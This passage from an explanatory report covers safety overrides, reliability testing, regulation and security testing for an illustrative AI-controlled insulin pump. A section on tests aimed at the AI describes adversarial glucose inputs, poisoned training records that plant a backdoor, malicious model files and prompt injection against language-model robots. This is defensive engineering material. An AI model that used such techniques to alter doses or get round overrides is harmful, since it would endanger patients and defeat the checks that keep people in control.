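| 59 | Above 5% | 10 minutes | 118 hours |
| 299 | Above 1% | 50 minutes | 598 hours |
| 2,995 | Above 0.1% | 8.3 hours | 5,990 hours |

Showing that the button fails less than once in 1,000 presses takes about 3,000 presses without a failure, or one long day of testing. If one press fails, the maker needs about 4,700 presses in total to support the same claim. The maker can discard the failure only if engineers have found and fixed its cause, and the count must then restart at zero because the earlier presses tested a different design.

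The presses also have to be independent, so 3,000 presses on one pump don't qualify. If engineers press the stop button 100 times on each of 30 pumps, they have checked only 30 pumps for a manufacturing defect that disables the stop. If none fail, the test rules out only defects that affect more than about 10% of pumps. A day of testing on new pumps also can't reveal wear between inspections, which the average probability of failure on demand is meant to account for.

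Running enough trials is much harder with people than with a test rig, which can repeat the same press thousands of times. A nurse can be surprised by the alarm only once or twice. Nurses also differ from one another, and the same nurse responds differently at the start and end of a shift. Finding 3,000 nurses who have never encountered the alarm would be far too expensive for one feature of one pump.

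Even a target of fewer than 1 late response in 10 is difficult to demonstrate. The maker could test 29 nurses and require all to respond on time. But if the true rate of late responses is 5%, half the limit, the chance that all 29 respond on time is only 23%. For an 80% chance of passing, the maker would have to test roughly 180 nurses and allow up to 11 to be late.

The 6,000 drills a year help, but many involve the same staff, who learn to recognise a drill. Averaging the results across hospitals can also hide one very slow ward. Twelve successful drills in a year on a single ward rule out only failure rates above 22% for that ward.

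A design that doesn't need a very reliable nurse is therefore better. If the automatic switch fails in 1 fault out of 1,000 and the nurse is late 1 time in 10, both fail in 1 fault out of 10,000, provided the failures are independent. Here they aren't fully independent, because the switch and the nurse both rely on the monitor. Neither acts if the monitor misses the fault, so its miss rate needs a separate estimate.

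### Why random trials say little about attackers

These bounds apply to the conditions that the testers sampled. Suppose the stop button fails only when the battery is below 5% and an update is installing, which happens in 1 in 100,000 trials. A series of 3,000 random trials has about a 3% chance of including that combination. The button will almost certainly pass, which is a reasonable result for accidental faults.

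An attacker who discovers the combination can start an update and wait for the battery to run down. The stop then fails nearly every time, possibly on many pumps at once. More random trials would barely help, because an attacker can choose conditions that rarely occur in normal use.

Evidence that the override withstands attackers has to come from elsewhere. The maker can argue from the wiring that no software can hold the motor circuit closed, then hire skilled people to try to prove that wrong. If they can't, that is useful evidence, but it can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

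### What medical-device regulators accept

IEC 62366-1, the international standard for medical device usability, requires an evaluation of the finished user interface. FDA calls this human factors validation testing and recommends at least 15 participants for each distinct user group. Nurses and doctors would probably count as separate groups for the example pump, because only doctors can authorise a higher dose cap. The maker would then need at least 30 participants.

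The sample size of 15 comes from a 2003 study by Faulkner, in which 60 people used a piece of software. Samples of 15 users found 97% of the known problems on average, and never less than 90%. This supports using 15 people to find design faults, but not to measure reliability. FDA says the purpose is not to quantify how often an error occurs. If 1 nurse in 20 would make a dangerous mistake, a trial with 15 nurses has a 46% chance of missing it.

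FDA's approach is also stricter than a pass mark because one serious error can force a redesign. The maker has to trace each such error to its cause, and it can't just promise more training or clearer instructions without new data showing that they work.

FDA revised this guidance on 3 August 2026. According to Research Collective, a human-factors consultancy, the changes bring the definitions closer to IEC 62366-1 and remove the old outline for reports. Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) finds no fundamental change in what the agency expects of validation testing.

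A separate guidance, in use since 1 August 2026, covers how much of this evidence makers should submit. The transcript of a July town hall by FDA staff, FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), gives examples. If the maker of an implanted infusion pump replaces a monochrome programming screen with a colour touchscreen, FDA expects a full report and a new validation study. If the maker of software that detects growths in the gut improves the algorithm without changing the interface, a short justification and summary are enough.

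FDA's second example would be a poor model for the example pump. Retraining the controller can change the nurse's task even if every button stays where it was. If the controller raises the insulin rate faster, she has less time to respond, and if it sets off more false alarms, she may start to ignore alarms. The software in FDA's example only detects growths, so the agency may well treat a dose-setting controller differently. The categories also govern only what a maker submits. FDA staff stress that the duty to manage risks remains. The pump's maker should repeat the timing tests after each retraining, even if nobody asks for the results.

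### What the UN vehicle rules require

UN vehicle regulations treat driver assistance and automated driving differently. The UN regulation on driver control assistance systems relies on the driver as the safeguard. It holds drivers responsible at all times and expects them to monitor the road and the vehicle constantly. The test-track crashes described earlier give some reason to doubt that drivers can keep up this monitoring.

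UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping, governs how a car hands control back to the driver. After asking the driver to take over, the car must normally wait at least 10 seconds before it begins to stop by itself. That is only 2 seconds more than the drivers had in the deliberately hard simulator test described earlier.

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle-standards forum approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. One, provisionally numbered 185, is a regulation under which countries approve vehicle types. It is not yet in force; a notification from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July gives countries six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. The other is a parallel global technical regulation. It calls for virtual,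 track and real-world testing and a documented safety case (the maker's argument that the vehicle is safe), according to the summary in *ADS* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules.

At a meeting in March, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, explained that both drafts rely more on the maker's safety management, its safety case and monitoring after sale than on a standard test with a pass mark. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reproduces the session report.

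A maker can tune a car to pass a fixed test, and no short list of tests could cover everything an automated car will meet. But without a fixed list, the approval authority has to judge whether the maker's handover tests were hard enough, and the guidance on how to do that has lagged behind the rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists a draft reflecting a spring workshop, with a restructured version due in September.

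The handover rules may also change. One proposal, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would require the car to go to its own fallback when too little time remains for a handover, instead of starting one. Another change would require the user to be physically in a position to operate the controls, rather than to touch the steering wheel. The first seems clearly right, given how long some drivers take. The second is harder to judge, because a person can sit in the right position and still not know what is happening on the road.

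### How to spot a weak claim

When regulators rely on a maker's own argument, somebody has to read it sceptically. It helps to ask which parts were working when the override passed its test. Three claims that might appear in the pump's safety file show why:

- "The suspend button passed 3,000 presses without a failure." This may be a test of the button alone. The reviewer should ask whether the engineers measured at the motor, how many pumps they used, and what the AI's processor was doing. If it was running normally, the test says nothing about a compromise.
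- "All 15 nurses stopped the pump within 20 seconds." They probably knew that an alarm was coming. The reviewer should ask what the nurses had been told, how long ago they had trained, what else they were doing, and how long the slowest response took in unannounced drills.
- "The remote stop takes effect in 200 milliseconds." That is a figure for a healthy network. The reviewer needs the results with the network slow, cut off, and under an attacker's control, and evidence that the bedside button works in all three cases.

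The failed tests are also worth asking for. Fault injection on a new device nearly always finds a problem, so a file that contains only successes suggests the tests were too gentle or the maker left out the bad results. A list of failed tests, with the design change and repeat test that followed each one, is much more convincing.

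## Security testing by the developer

*Security testing* means looking for flaws before an attacker finds them. One part of it is attacking the pump's stop circuit to check the maker's claims. With testing, fewer attacks succeed, so nurses have fewer patients to rescue, and the maker learns which flaws would disable the AI and the override together.

Those shared flaws can cause most of the harm. Suppose, again with illustrative figures, that testers find 20 flaws in the example pump that would let an attacker change the dose. With 18 of them, the override still works, but the nurse arrives too late to prevent harm in one attack out of ten. The other two also disable the override, so every attack that uses them harms the patient. If an attacker used each flaw once, the 18 would harm 1.8 patients on average and the other two would harm 2. Repairing those two would prevent more harm than repairing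 the other 18.

### Threat model

A *threat model* sets out what an attacker could do to a system and how the maker will respond. *Cybersecurity Risk Analysis for Medical Devices in the Era of Evolving Technologies* (Chase, Christey Coley and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US research organisation MITRE, points makers to a method based on four questions. They are usually worded as follows: What are we working on? What can go wrong? What are we going to do about it? Did we do a good job?

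The developer starts with a threat model, which includes a diagram of every part and connection and states the assumptions about the attacker. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), the agency's guidance on what device makers should submit before sale, advises them to assume that an attacker controls the hospital network and can alter, drop or replay messages. It also recommends that the threat model cover manufacturing, maintenance, updates and disposal.

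The team then follows each connection and asks what an attacker with access to it could make the motor do, and whether the stop would still work. On the pump, this would show that one update server can rewrite the software on both processors. Threat modelling can find such design flaws before anyone writes code. It doesn't find programming errors, and it misses anything that isn't on the diagram, such as a service port that an engineer added for repairs.

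FDA also asks for a separate analysis of attacks that could harm several patients at once. Its example is a set of bedside monitors that restart together when there are too few staff to watch every patient. The same analysis for the pump should assume that one nurse has to respond to 20 alarms.

### Component inventory

A *software bill of materials* is a machine-readable list of the software components in a device, including those that other components depend on. The maker compares it with public databases of known flaws. Two sets of flaws that FDA cites, URGENT/11 and SweynTooth, were in widely used third-party components and raised safety concerns about many kinds of device. The agency also wants to know whether each supplier still maintains its component and when support will end, since a pump may stay in use after that date.

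When testing the override, the maker should compare the software inventories of the two processors. If both use the same Bluetooth software, a single flaw might let an attacker take over both the learned controller and the dose cap. The comparison takes a few minutes once the inventories exist, and it can reveal a common-cause failure that a wiring diagram wouldn't show.

An ordinary inventory may leave out much of the AI. NIST's (2026) draft outline of security controls for predictive AI includes machine-learning libraries, model designs and data pipelines in the configuration that an organisation should record. The pump's maker should also log which patient records it used to train each version, so that it can identify the affected controllers if it later learns that someone tampered with one hospital's records.

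An inventory helps only with flaws that someone has already published. It also produces false leads, because a component may have a flaw in a function that the pump never uses.

### Code analysis

*Static analysis* examines a program without running it, while *dynamic analysis* examines it as it runs. Both are good at finding familiar mistakes, such as writing data past the end of the memory reserved for that data. FDA expects them to include a search for passwords that are hard-coded, left at their defaults or easy to guess. On the pump, a single hard-coded service password could give an attacker access to all 10,000 devices.

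These tools are worse at finding design flaws. If the program correctly carries out a command that it should have refused, the code may look normal. The second processor's program is short enough that engineers can also read all of it. If it has 2,000 lines, two engineers reading 200 lines an hour can each finish it in ten hours.

Nobody can check the learned controller that way. Chase and colleagues explain that engineers can step through a conventional program to find the cause of an error but have no good equivalent for most AI, so they can't be fully confident that a repair will always work. The report attributes part of this problem to AI that gives different outputs for identical inputs. Many language models do this, but a fixed controller like the pump's should give the same rate each time for the same readings, so engineers can at least reproduce a bad dose even if they can't explain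 it.

Chase and colleagues also warn that AI-written code could contain unusual bugs that these tools miss, because many of the tools look for established patterns. This is plausible, but they give no measurements. Their report draws on published literature and interviews with manufacturers, hospitals, consultants and security vendors. The interviews did not cover how often manufacturers use AI-written code.

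### Fuzzing

*Fuzzing* means sending a program large numbers of malformed inputs and watching for crashes, freezes or other faults. A typical fuzzer starts with valid messages and changes them slightly. For example, it might send the pump a sensor message with a stated length of 200 bytes that contains only 20. Fuzzing is good at finding errors in the code that reads incoming data, which is often the first code an attacker can reach.

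Testing can cover only a tiny share of the possible inputs when messages are long. A 100-byte message, for example, has about 10^241 possible values. The link between the pump's two processors carries only one number. If that number is 16 bits long, a rig that tries ten values a second can test all 65,536 in under two hours. The order and timing of messages can still cause problems, but being able to test every value is a strong argument for keeping the link simple.

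As in fault injection, engineers should keep pressing the stop button during fuzzing and record which processor crashes. If the AI's processor crashes, delivery should switch to the fixed rate. A crash of the second processor is more serious because it can disable both the dose cap and the fixed rate.

A fuzzer can easily miss a fault that doesn't cause a crash. For example, the pump may keep running normally after it accepts a forged command to raise the dose cap. Testers therefore have to give the fuzzer a rule to check, such as "the motor never delivers more than 1.5 units an hour". They also need a test version without message authentication, because otherwise the pump will reject nearly every altered message before it reaches the code that runs after authentication.

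### Penetration testing

In a *penetration test*, skilled people get the finished device, some documentation and a limited amount of time to try to break into it. Their main advantage over automated tools is that they can combine several minor flaws into a serious attack.

Testers whose goal is to "gain access" may stop once they control the AI's processor. The maker of a drug pump should give them control of that processor at the start and ask them to keep the motor running after someone presses the stop button, or to raise the dose above the cap without setting off an alarm.

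FDA wants the report to state the testers' independence and expertise, along with the scope, duration, methods and findings. If an outside company did the testing, the maker should submit that company's original report. These details help a reader interpret a clean result, because two testers finding nothing in three days is much weaker evidence than six finding nothing in a month. Scope can be a particular problem for devices that rely on cloud services. Chase and colleagues note that a maker may find it hard to test a cloud provider's systems and must follow the provider's rules when doing so.

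Two teams working separately can give a rough idea of how much they both missed. If the first finds *a* flaws, the second finds *b*, and *m* are the same, the estimated total is

*N* ≈ *ab*/*m*.

Suppose the teams find 12 and 10 flaws in the pump, with 6 in common. The estimated total is 20, and they have found 16 between them, so about 4 remain. If only 2 were in common, the estimate would be 60, with 40 still undiscovered. The formula assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find, but both teams tend to find the easy ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. A small overlap is still a useful warning that many flaws may remain.

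### Tests aimed at the AI

An attacker can target a learned controller through its inputs, its training data or its model file. Chase and colleagues give the example of an insulin pump that uses AI to calculate a bolus (a single larger dose), where the AI contributes directly to what the device must do. Their advice on testing such AI is fairly general, so the pump's maker would have to work out the details of the tests.

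**Manipulated inputs.** The test program starts with genuine glucose readings and searches for small changes that make the controller request the most insulin. It keeps every reading plausible, as Elnawawy and colleagues did in the experiments described earlier. Because the dose cap already limits the harm, the test mainly measures how little an attacker has to change and whether the monitor detects it. A failed search is weak evidence of safety, because a better search might succeed.

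To test the effect of tampered training data, engineers plant false patient records, retrain the controller and measure how the doses change. This shows how many records an attacker would need to alter. Detecting whether someone has already tampered with the real data is much harder, because the attacker may have created a *backdoor*, in which the controller behaves normally until it receives a particular sequence of readings.

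Suppose the sensor reports values from 4.0 to 12.0 mmol/L in steps of 0.1, which gives 81 possible readings. A computer that tests 1,000 sequences a second could try every sequence of three readings in about nine minutes, but trying every sequence of six would take about nine years. The maker therefore has to control who can change the records as well as test the result. Chase and colleagues point out that an attack on a cloud service used for training could put the same corrupted algorithm into every device.

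They also contrast "locked" models, which stop learning before release, with adaptive ones, which continue to learn in use. Adaptive models may skip the comparison with a fixed set of test data and are more exposed to malicious data. A locked model is clearly better for the pump, because an adaptive one would keep changing after release and all these tests would apply to a version that no longer exists.

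Testers try to install three model files on the pump: an altered file, a damaged file, and an old file with a valid signature and a known flaw. The pump should refuse all three. The damaged file matters because some model formats can run code as they load, so a file that appears to contain only data can take over the processor. These tests do not detect a poisoned model that the maker has signed.

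A robot that takes instructions through a language model also needs testing for *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text or speech that the model processes. Makers can add filters, but Chase and colleagues warn that these may not fully control the model's behaviour, and that many attacks target systems that already have restrictions. A filter is therefore a poor substitute for a speed limit that the model can't change. Chase and colleagues recommend testing by human experts, who can explore a system's quirks in ways that automated tools can't.

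### Requirements for developers

SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, covers this work in control SA-11. According to CSF Tools' *SA-11*, which reproduces the text, the organisation acquiring a system must require its developer to:

1. Plan and carry out continuing security and privacy assessments.
2. Test at a stated frequency, depth and coverage.
3. Produce evidence of the testing and its results.
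4. Have a flaw-remediation process that others can verify.
5. Correct the flaws that testing finds.

NIST's recommended control sets include SA-11 for moderate- and high-impact systems, including industrial ones, but not for low-impact systems. The control leaves the buyer to set the frequency, depth and coverage of testing. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 SA-11* explains that depth means rigour and level of detail, while coverage means the number and type of items tested. A hospital that leaves these vague may get very little testing. For the pump, it could require tests of every interface on both processors before each release, with the stop button pressed during each simulated attack.

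NIST is also writing *overlays*, which adapt its general controls to particular uses of AI. The outline mentioned above covers predictive AI, the category that best fits the pump's controller. It includes an extension of SA-11 under which developers update their threat model from development to deployment and track flaws in the model, the data sets and the tools. It also lists penetration testing and fail-safe procedures as proposed additions.

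The outline is a poor fit for a device that can kill, because it assumes a system of moderate impact and its two examples are predicting when equipment needs maintenance and screening job applicants. A pump maker would have to add stricter controls. NIST planned to publish a full draft by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026 (April to June) and to finish the series in 2027. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* records that the project was renamed in October 2026, but lists no public draft after the January outline. NIST also plans a separate overlay for AI developers. For now, SA-11 itself is a firmer basis for a contract than the outline.

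For medical devices sold in the United States, the FDA guidance has more practical force. The 3 February 2026 version changed little about testing. *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance to align with QMSR* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the revision updated references from the old quality-system rules to the new ones. FDA classed the revision as Level 2, a category for minor changes and clarifications, according to DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026).

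The guidance recommends every test described above except those specific to AI, although its security objectives explicitly apply to devices that contain AI. It isn't binding, but part of it overlaps with section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which is. Section 524B covers "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. FDA includes devices that can connect unintentionally, so a maker can't avoid these requirements by telling hospitals to keep the pump offline. Makers must submit a software bill of materials and a plan for handling flaws after sale, and they must maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of security.

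*Regulatory Approaches to Cybersecurity Risk Management for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software* (Jung and Son, 2026) compares ten regulatory documents from Korea, the United States and the European Union. Jung and Son argue that makers have to follow such guidance in practice to get a device approved, even though it is formally optional. One of them prepares approval applications professionally, which gives her direct experience of the process but may also colour her view of it.

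### Ranking flaws by their effect on the override

This testing will give a maker a long list of flaws, and the maker must decide which to repair first. Ordinary safety analysis multiplies the severity of a harm by its probability. FDA considers this method unsuitable for attacks because nobody can estimate their likelihood from past incidents. It tells makers to assess how easily an attacker could exploit each flaw instead.

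Ease of attack isn't enough by itself. For a safety-critical device, the maker should first ask whether the flaw can change the device's physical action, and then whether the override would still protect people during an attack. The number of devices affected and the ease of attack can settle the order among flaws that remain close. The table ranks three invented flaws in the example pump:

| Flaw | Ease of attack | Effect on the dose | Does the override still protect the patient? | Rank |
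| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anyone on the hospital network can read the glucose log | An hour with free tools | None | Yes | 3 |
| A malformed sensor message gives control of the AI's processor | Two weeks of work, then within 10 metres of the pump | Up to the cap of 1.5 units an hour | Usually; the cap, alarm and stop button still work | 2 |
| A stolen update key lets an attacker rewrite the second processor | Months of work and access to the maker's network | Up to 25 units an hour | No; the button works, but the cap, alarm and automatic switch do not | 1 |

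Ranking by ease alone would reverse this order. The maker also has to judge the override against the time available. With the update-key flaw, the hard-wired button can still stop the motor, but at 25 units an hour the patient gets a dangerous surplus within four minutes, and no alarm alerts the nurse. A simple checklist might miss this problem if it only records whether the override still works.

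The maker can compare the two dangerous flaws without estimating how likely either attack is. An attack through the sensor message might reach all 20 pumps on a ward. If the nurse is late for one patient in ten, 2 patients would be harmed. An attack through the update key could harm 10,000. The update key should therefore come first unless an attack through it is more than 5,000 times less likely than one through the sensor message. Even if the nurse rescued none of the 20 patients, that threshold would be 500 times.

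Flaws can also combine, so the maker needs to rank whole attacks as well as single flaws. If the readable glucose log contained a password for the maker's update server, the easiest flaw would give an attacker a route to the most dangerous one. The log flaw should then move to the top of the list, since removing the password would block that route.

A flaw that only silences the pump's alarm is easy to rank too low because it changes no dose and harms nobody until something else goes wrong. Jung and Son found that all three jurisdictions mostly base safety reporting on harm to patients, while makers often handle vulnerabilities and near misses through separate information-security processes. The people responsible for safety could therefore give a silenced alarm little attention. When ranking this flaw, the maker should assume that a dosing fault is already present and assess how the missing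 alarm could then harm the patient.

### When AI searches for flaws

AI models can also read code, suggest where it might fail and write inputs to test those suggestions. This can help both developers and attackers. An attacker could buy a second-hand pump, copy its software and search it for flaws for as long as they liked.

This makes any rating of ease temporary. FDA already warns that flaws a penetration tester can exploit will probably become easier for attackers to exploit over the device's life. If a new tool cut the work on the malformed sensor message from two weeks to a day, that flaw would become more urgent, but its effect on the dose and the override would stay the same. This is another reason to rank flaws by physical effect first and to review the ease ratings regularly.

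It is less clear how well such tools work on device software. Chase and colleagues discuss AI as a target and as a possible way to write code, but not as a way to find flaws, and FDA's list of recommended tests doesn't include that use. Good results on websites or desktop programs may not carry over to a pump, whose software may run only on its own chips and respond to signals from a sensor and a motor. Without that hardware or a good simulation of it, the tool may be unable to confirm suspected flaws.

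The device maker can check a vendor's claims about a security testing tool on its own product. Engineers plant 20 known flaws in a copy of the pump's software, including several that affect the override, and count how many the tool finds. If it finds 14, its measured detection rate is 70%, but with so few flaws the true rate could be from about 46% to 88%. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones.

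False reports also take up engineers' time. If the tool lists 300 possible flaws and only 15 are real, checking each one for an hour takes 300 hours, or 20 hours per real flaw. That could still be worthwhile if one of the 15 would disable the dose cap on every pump. The engineers should start with reports about the second processor and the update channel, where a real flaw would do the most harm.

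## Fixing flaws quickly without making the device less safe

Finding and ranking a flaw doesn't protect anyone until the repair is running on the pumps. That can take months, and much of the delay often comes after engineers finish writing it. Hurrying is also dangerous, because a bad update can put a new fault on every pump at once.

### One flaw from report to last repair

One of the flaws in the example pump was a malformed sensor message that lets an attacker within 10 metres take over the AI's processor. Suppose an outside researcher finds it and emails the maker. (The dates, like all figures for the pump, are illustrative.)

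1. Receipt, day 0. An engineer reproduces the attack on a spare pump and replies to the researcher.
2. Triage, day 2. The team ranks the flaw by its effect on the dose and the override. It also checks whether the second processor contains the same faulty code.
3. Interim protection, day 3. The maker tells every hospital what to do until the repair arrives.
4. Correction, day 10. The faulty code trusts the length stated in each message. Engineers make it check the real length and look for the same mistake elsewhere.
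5. Regression test, days 10 to 28. A *regression* is something that worked before a change and no longer does. The team repeats the attack, then reruns the tests of the stop button, dose cap, alarm and fixed rate.
6. Signed release, day 30. Two people approve the update and sign it with the key that the pumps check.
7. Installation, on average 60 days later.
8. Confirmation. The maker checks that every pump is running the repaired version.

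FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* lists coordinated disclosure among the procedures that makers of new connected devices must have. This usually means the researcher who finds a flaw and the maker agree when to publish it. The process depends on someone reading the researcher's email. Jung and Son recommend handling such reports through the same quality system that corrects safety defects. They found this feasible, but regulators don't consistently require it.

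Installation is slow because a pump can't restart while it is treating someone. If each installation takes ten minutes, a ward with 20 pumps needs a little over three hours, so nearly all of the 60 days is spent waiting for pumps to be free. The maker could probably shorten the wait a lot by lending each ward one repaired spare to swap in.

Each pump's second processor should report a hash of its installed files so that the maker can confirm the update, because the update server's log records only what the server sent, not what the pump is running. The maker should compare these reports with its list of 10,000 serial numbers. A pump that doesn't report may be in a cupboard, in another hospital, or under an attacker's control.

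### Protection until the repair arrives

Hospitals can switch off the AI function, disconnect the device, or go over to manual treatment. Each of these needs a working override.

Switching off the AI leaves the pump on its fixed rate. With this flaw, switching it off works only if the second processor makes the change and then ignores any requests from the AI's processor. The touchscreen design described earlier has no second processor, so this fix would not work on it.

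Disconnecting a pump from the hospital network wouldn't block this attack, because it arrives through the sensor's radio. Turning off the radio would block it, but the controller would then have no glucose readings, so the pump would have to run at its fixed rate anyway. A pump disconnected from the network also can't download the repair, so someone has to install it by hand.

Manual treatment, which means stopping the pump and injecting insulin, protects against any flaw in the pump's software, provided that the stop button cuts power to the motor. According to a timeline by the software-security company Black Duck, in July 2015 the FDA went as far as advising hospitals to stop using Hospira's Symbiq infusion system, after researchers showed that an attacker could reach it through a hospital's network.

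That would probably be excessive for the sensor-message flaw, because the cap, alarm and stop button still work and the attacker has to be nearby. The maker could recommend the fixed rate for patients most at risk from low glucose and let wards decide for the rest.

### How much each delay matters

*Exposure* is the number of devices multiplied by the average time each one runs with the flaw. With 30 days to a fix and a mean of 60 days to install it, the exposure is

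10,000 × (30 + 60) = 900,000 device-days.

| Change | Exposure in device-days | Saving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 900,000 | |
| Halve the time to a fix, to 15 days | 750,000 | 17% |
| Halve the mean time to install, to 30 days | 600,000 | 33% |
| Block 80% of attacks from day 5 with interim protection | Equivalent to 220,000 | 76% |

In the last row, each pump is fully exposed for 5 days and at a fifth of that risk for 85 days. Quickly telling hospitals what to do can therefore reduce risk more than quickly writing the repair, as long as the hospitals follow the instructions.

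Some pumps will wait much longer than the mean time for the repair. If installation times follow an exponential distribution, about 500 pumps will still lack the repair 180 days after its release.

The calculation also treats every day as equally dangerous. But releasing a fix can help attackers, who can compare the old and new software to see what changed. Suppose an attack is five times as likely on each day after the release. Halving the installation time then removes 45% of the risk, while halving the time before the fix is released removes less than 5%. The maker should therefore have spare pumps and instructions on the wards before it releases the fix.

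### Why a model is harder to repair than code

The repair for the sensor message is a few lines long, and engineers can work out which parts of the program use those lines. But if the learned controller gives too much insulin to patients who have just stopped taking steroids, which raise glucose, there is no single wrong line to correct. Engineers can add records from such patients and retrain the model, but retraining changes the same internal numbers that set the dose for everyone else.

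Suppose the team runs both versions on 5,000 recorded patient-nights. The old version gives a dangerous dose on 20 nights and the new one on 12. Even with this lower total, the new version may have corrected 15 of the original 20 and given a dangerous dose on 7 nights that the old one handled safely. A maker that compares only the totals will miss those 7 nights. Engineers should examine every newly dangerous night for common factors before release.

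Rare faults could remain even if no new dangerous doses occur in 5,000 nights. The true rate could still be about 1 in 1,700 nights, or up to 6 patients every night across 10,000 pumps.

Engineers may be able to fix the flaw more quickly outside the model. The second processor could apply a lower dose cap to patients who have recently stopped steroids, or the hospital could stop using the controller for them. Engineers can test a cap in days, and the cap gives them time to retrain the model properly.

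### Returning to an earlier version

If an update causes problems, the fastest fix is usually *rollback*, or returning to the previous version. The pump can keep two versions in separate areas of memory and install each update over the older one. If the new version fails its start-up tests, the second processor switches back to the previous version.

Attackers could also use rollback to bring back the sensor-message flaw. NIST's control for flaw remediation, SI-2, has an optional extension that calls for removing old versions after an update, which conflicts with keeping one for rollback.

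A reasonable compromise is to give the model and the program code separate version numbers. Once a code repair has run safely for a few weeks, the maker raises the lowest code version that the pump will accept. The pump can then return to an earlier model without reopening the flaw in the code. But the earlier model still overdoses patients who have stopped steroids, so returning to it must also restore the lower cap for those patients.

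Rollback works best when few pumps have the bad version. The maker could install an update on 100 pumps and wait three days before sending it to the rest. The wait increases exposure to the original flaw by about 30,000 device-days, or 3%. A new fault that affected 1 pump in 20 would almost certainly appear in the first 100.

### Change plans agreed in advance

Significant changes to a medical device normally need FDA review. If the pump's maker had to file a new application each time it retrained the controller, it might put off useful repairs.

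A *predetermined change control plan* lets FDA review a set of planned device changes in advance. FDA's guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers devices with AI software. According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan for AI-enabled device software*, a plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the maker will develop, validate and implement them, and assess their impact.

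Once FDA has authorised the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make the covered changes without a new application for each. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance also sets out when a change still needs a new application. The law firm Knobbe Martens points out that the guidance is not legally enforceable.

A sensible plan for the example pump might look like this:

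| Change | In the plan? | Condition or reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retrain on more records from the same kinds of patient | Yes | Engineers explain every newly dangerous night, and nurses still have enough time to respond |
| Lower the dose cap for some patients | Yes | Simulated patients with high glucose still get enough insulin |
| Raise the dose cap | No | It weakens the protection that every other safeguard relies on |
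| Use the controller for children | No | The original evidence doesn't cover them |

The plan helps only with repairs that the maker foresaw, so it should include the kinds of retraining that a fault would probably require. It also does not speed up installation, which accounts for two thirds of the exposure in the example.

The European Union may adopt something similar, though none of it is law yet. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* reports that a proposed reform would let makers agree such plans with notified bodies, the organisations that assess devices before sale. The European Parliament's health committee adopted its position on the reform on 3 December 2026. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that, under that position, some updates would no longer restart the whole assessment.

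### Legal duties and deadlines

| Rule | What it covers | Deadline | Does it bind the pump's maker? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Section 524B, US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | Connected medical devices submitted to FDA since 29 March 2023 | Critical flaws "as soon as possible" | Yes, for a new pump |
| FDA's 2016 postmarket guidance | Medical devices already on sale | Tell customers within 30 days, distribute a fix within 60 | No, but following it can spare the maker a separate report |
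| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting duties | Most connected products | First warning within 24 hours | No |
| UN Regulations 155 and 156 | Road vehicles | A "reasonable timeframe" | No |
| NIST control SI-2 | US federal systems, and organisations that adopt it | Each organisation sets its own | Only through a customer's contract |

Section 524B requires makers to address known unacceptable vulnerabilities on a "reasonably justified regular cycle", and critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks as soon as possible, outside that cycle, according to the text on govinfo, the US government's publishing site. The Act sets no number of days. The section took effect 90 days after 29 December 2022, according to the legal database Counsel Stack. It applies to new submissions, so a pump that FDA cleared earlier is exempt until a change requires a new submission.

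Under its 2016 guidance, FDA doesn't intend to enforce its usual reporting rule for a flaw with uncontrolled risk if the maker meets certain conditions. The flaw must not have killed or seriously harmed anyone, and the maker must belong to an organisation that shares information about threats. The maker must also tell customers about the flaw and interim protection within 30 days of learning of it, and validate and distribute the repair within 60 days. The maker in our example meets both deadlines even though the average pump runs with the flaw for 90 days, because the second deadline covers distributing the repair, not installing it.

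The Cyber Resilience Act is stricter about reporting. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that the reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026. A maker that learns attackers are already using a vulnerability in its product must send a warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a corrective measure becomes available. For severe security incidents, the first two deadlines are the same, but the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notification. The duties also cover products sold before the Act's main requirements start in December 2027.

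These deadlines don't apply to a flaw that a researcher reports but nobody has exploited. Medical devices are exempt altogether because their own laws already impose security requirements, according to Mondaq's *Exclusions and transitional scope under the EU Cyber Resilience Act*. Road vehicles under EU type approval and certified aviation products are also exempt, but industrial robots and controllers generally are not.

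The proposed medical-device reform would add a weaker version of this duty. Makers would have 30 days to report an exploited vulnerability or a severe incident, according to Health-ISAC's *Hacking Healthcare 1-26-2026* (2026). A factory robot's maker would have to warn the authorities 29 days sooner than an insulin pump's maker. Thirty days seems too long for a flaw that attackers are already using to change doses.

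UN Regulation 155 requires carmakers to monitor attacks and vulnerabilities, respond within a reasonable timeframe, and report to the approval authority at least once a year. Regulation 156, which governs software updates, requires that a car be able to restore the previous version or reach a safe state if an over-the-air update fails or is interrupted. The car must also prevent updates from being installed while driving if that could be unsafe. The EU has required both regulations for new vehicle types since July 2022 and for all new vehicles since July 2024.

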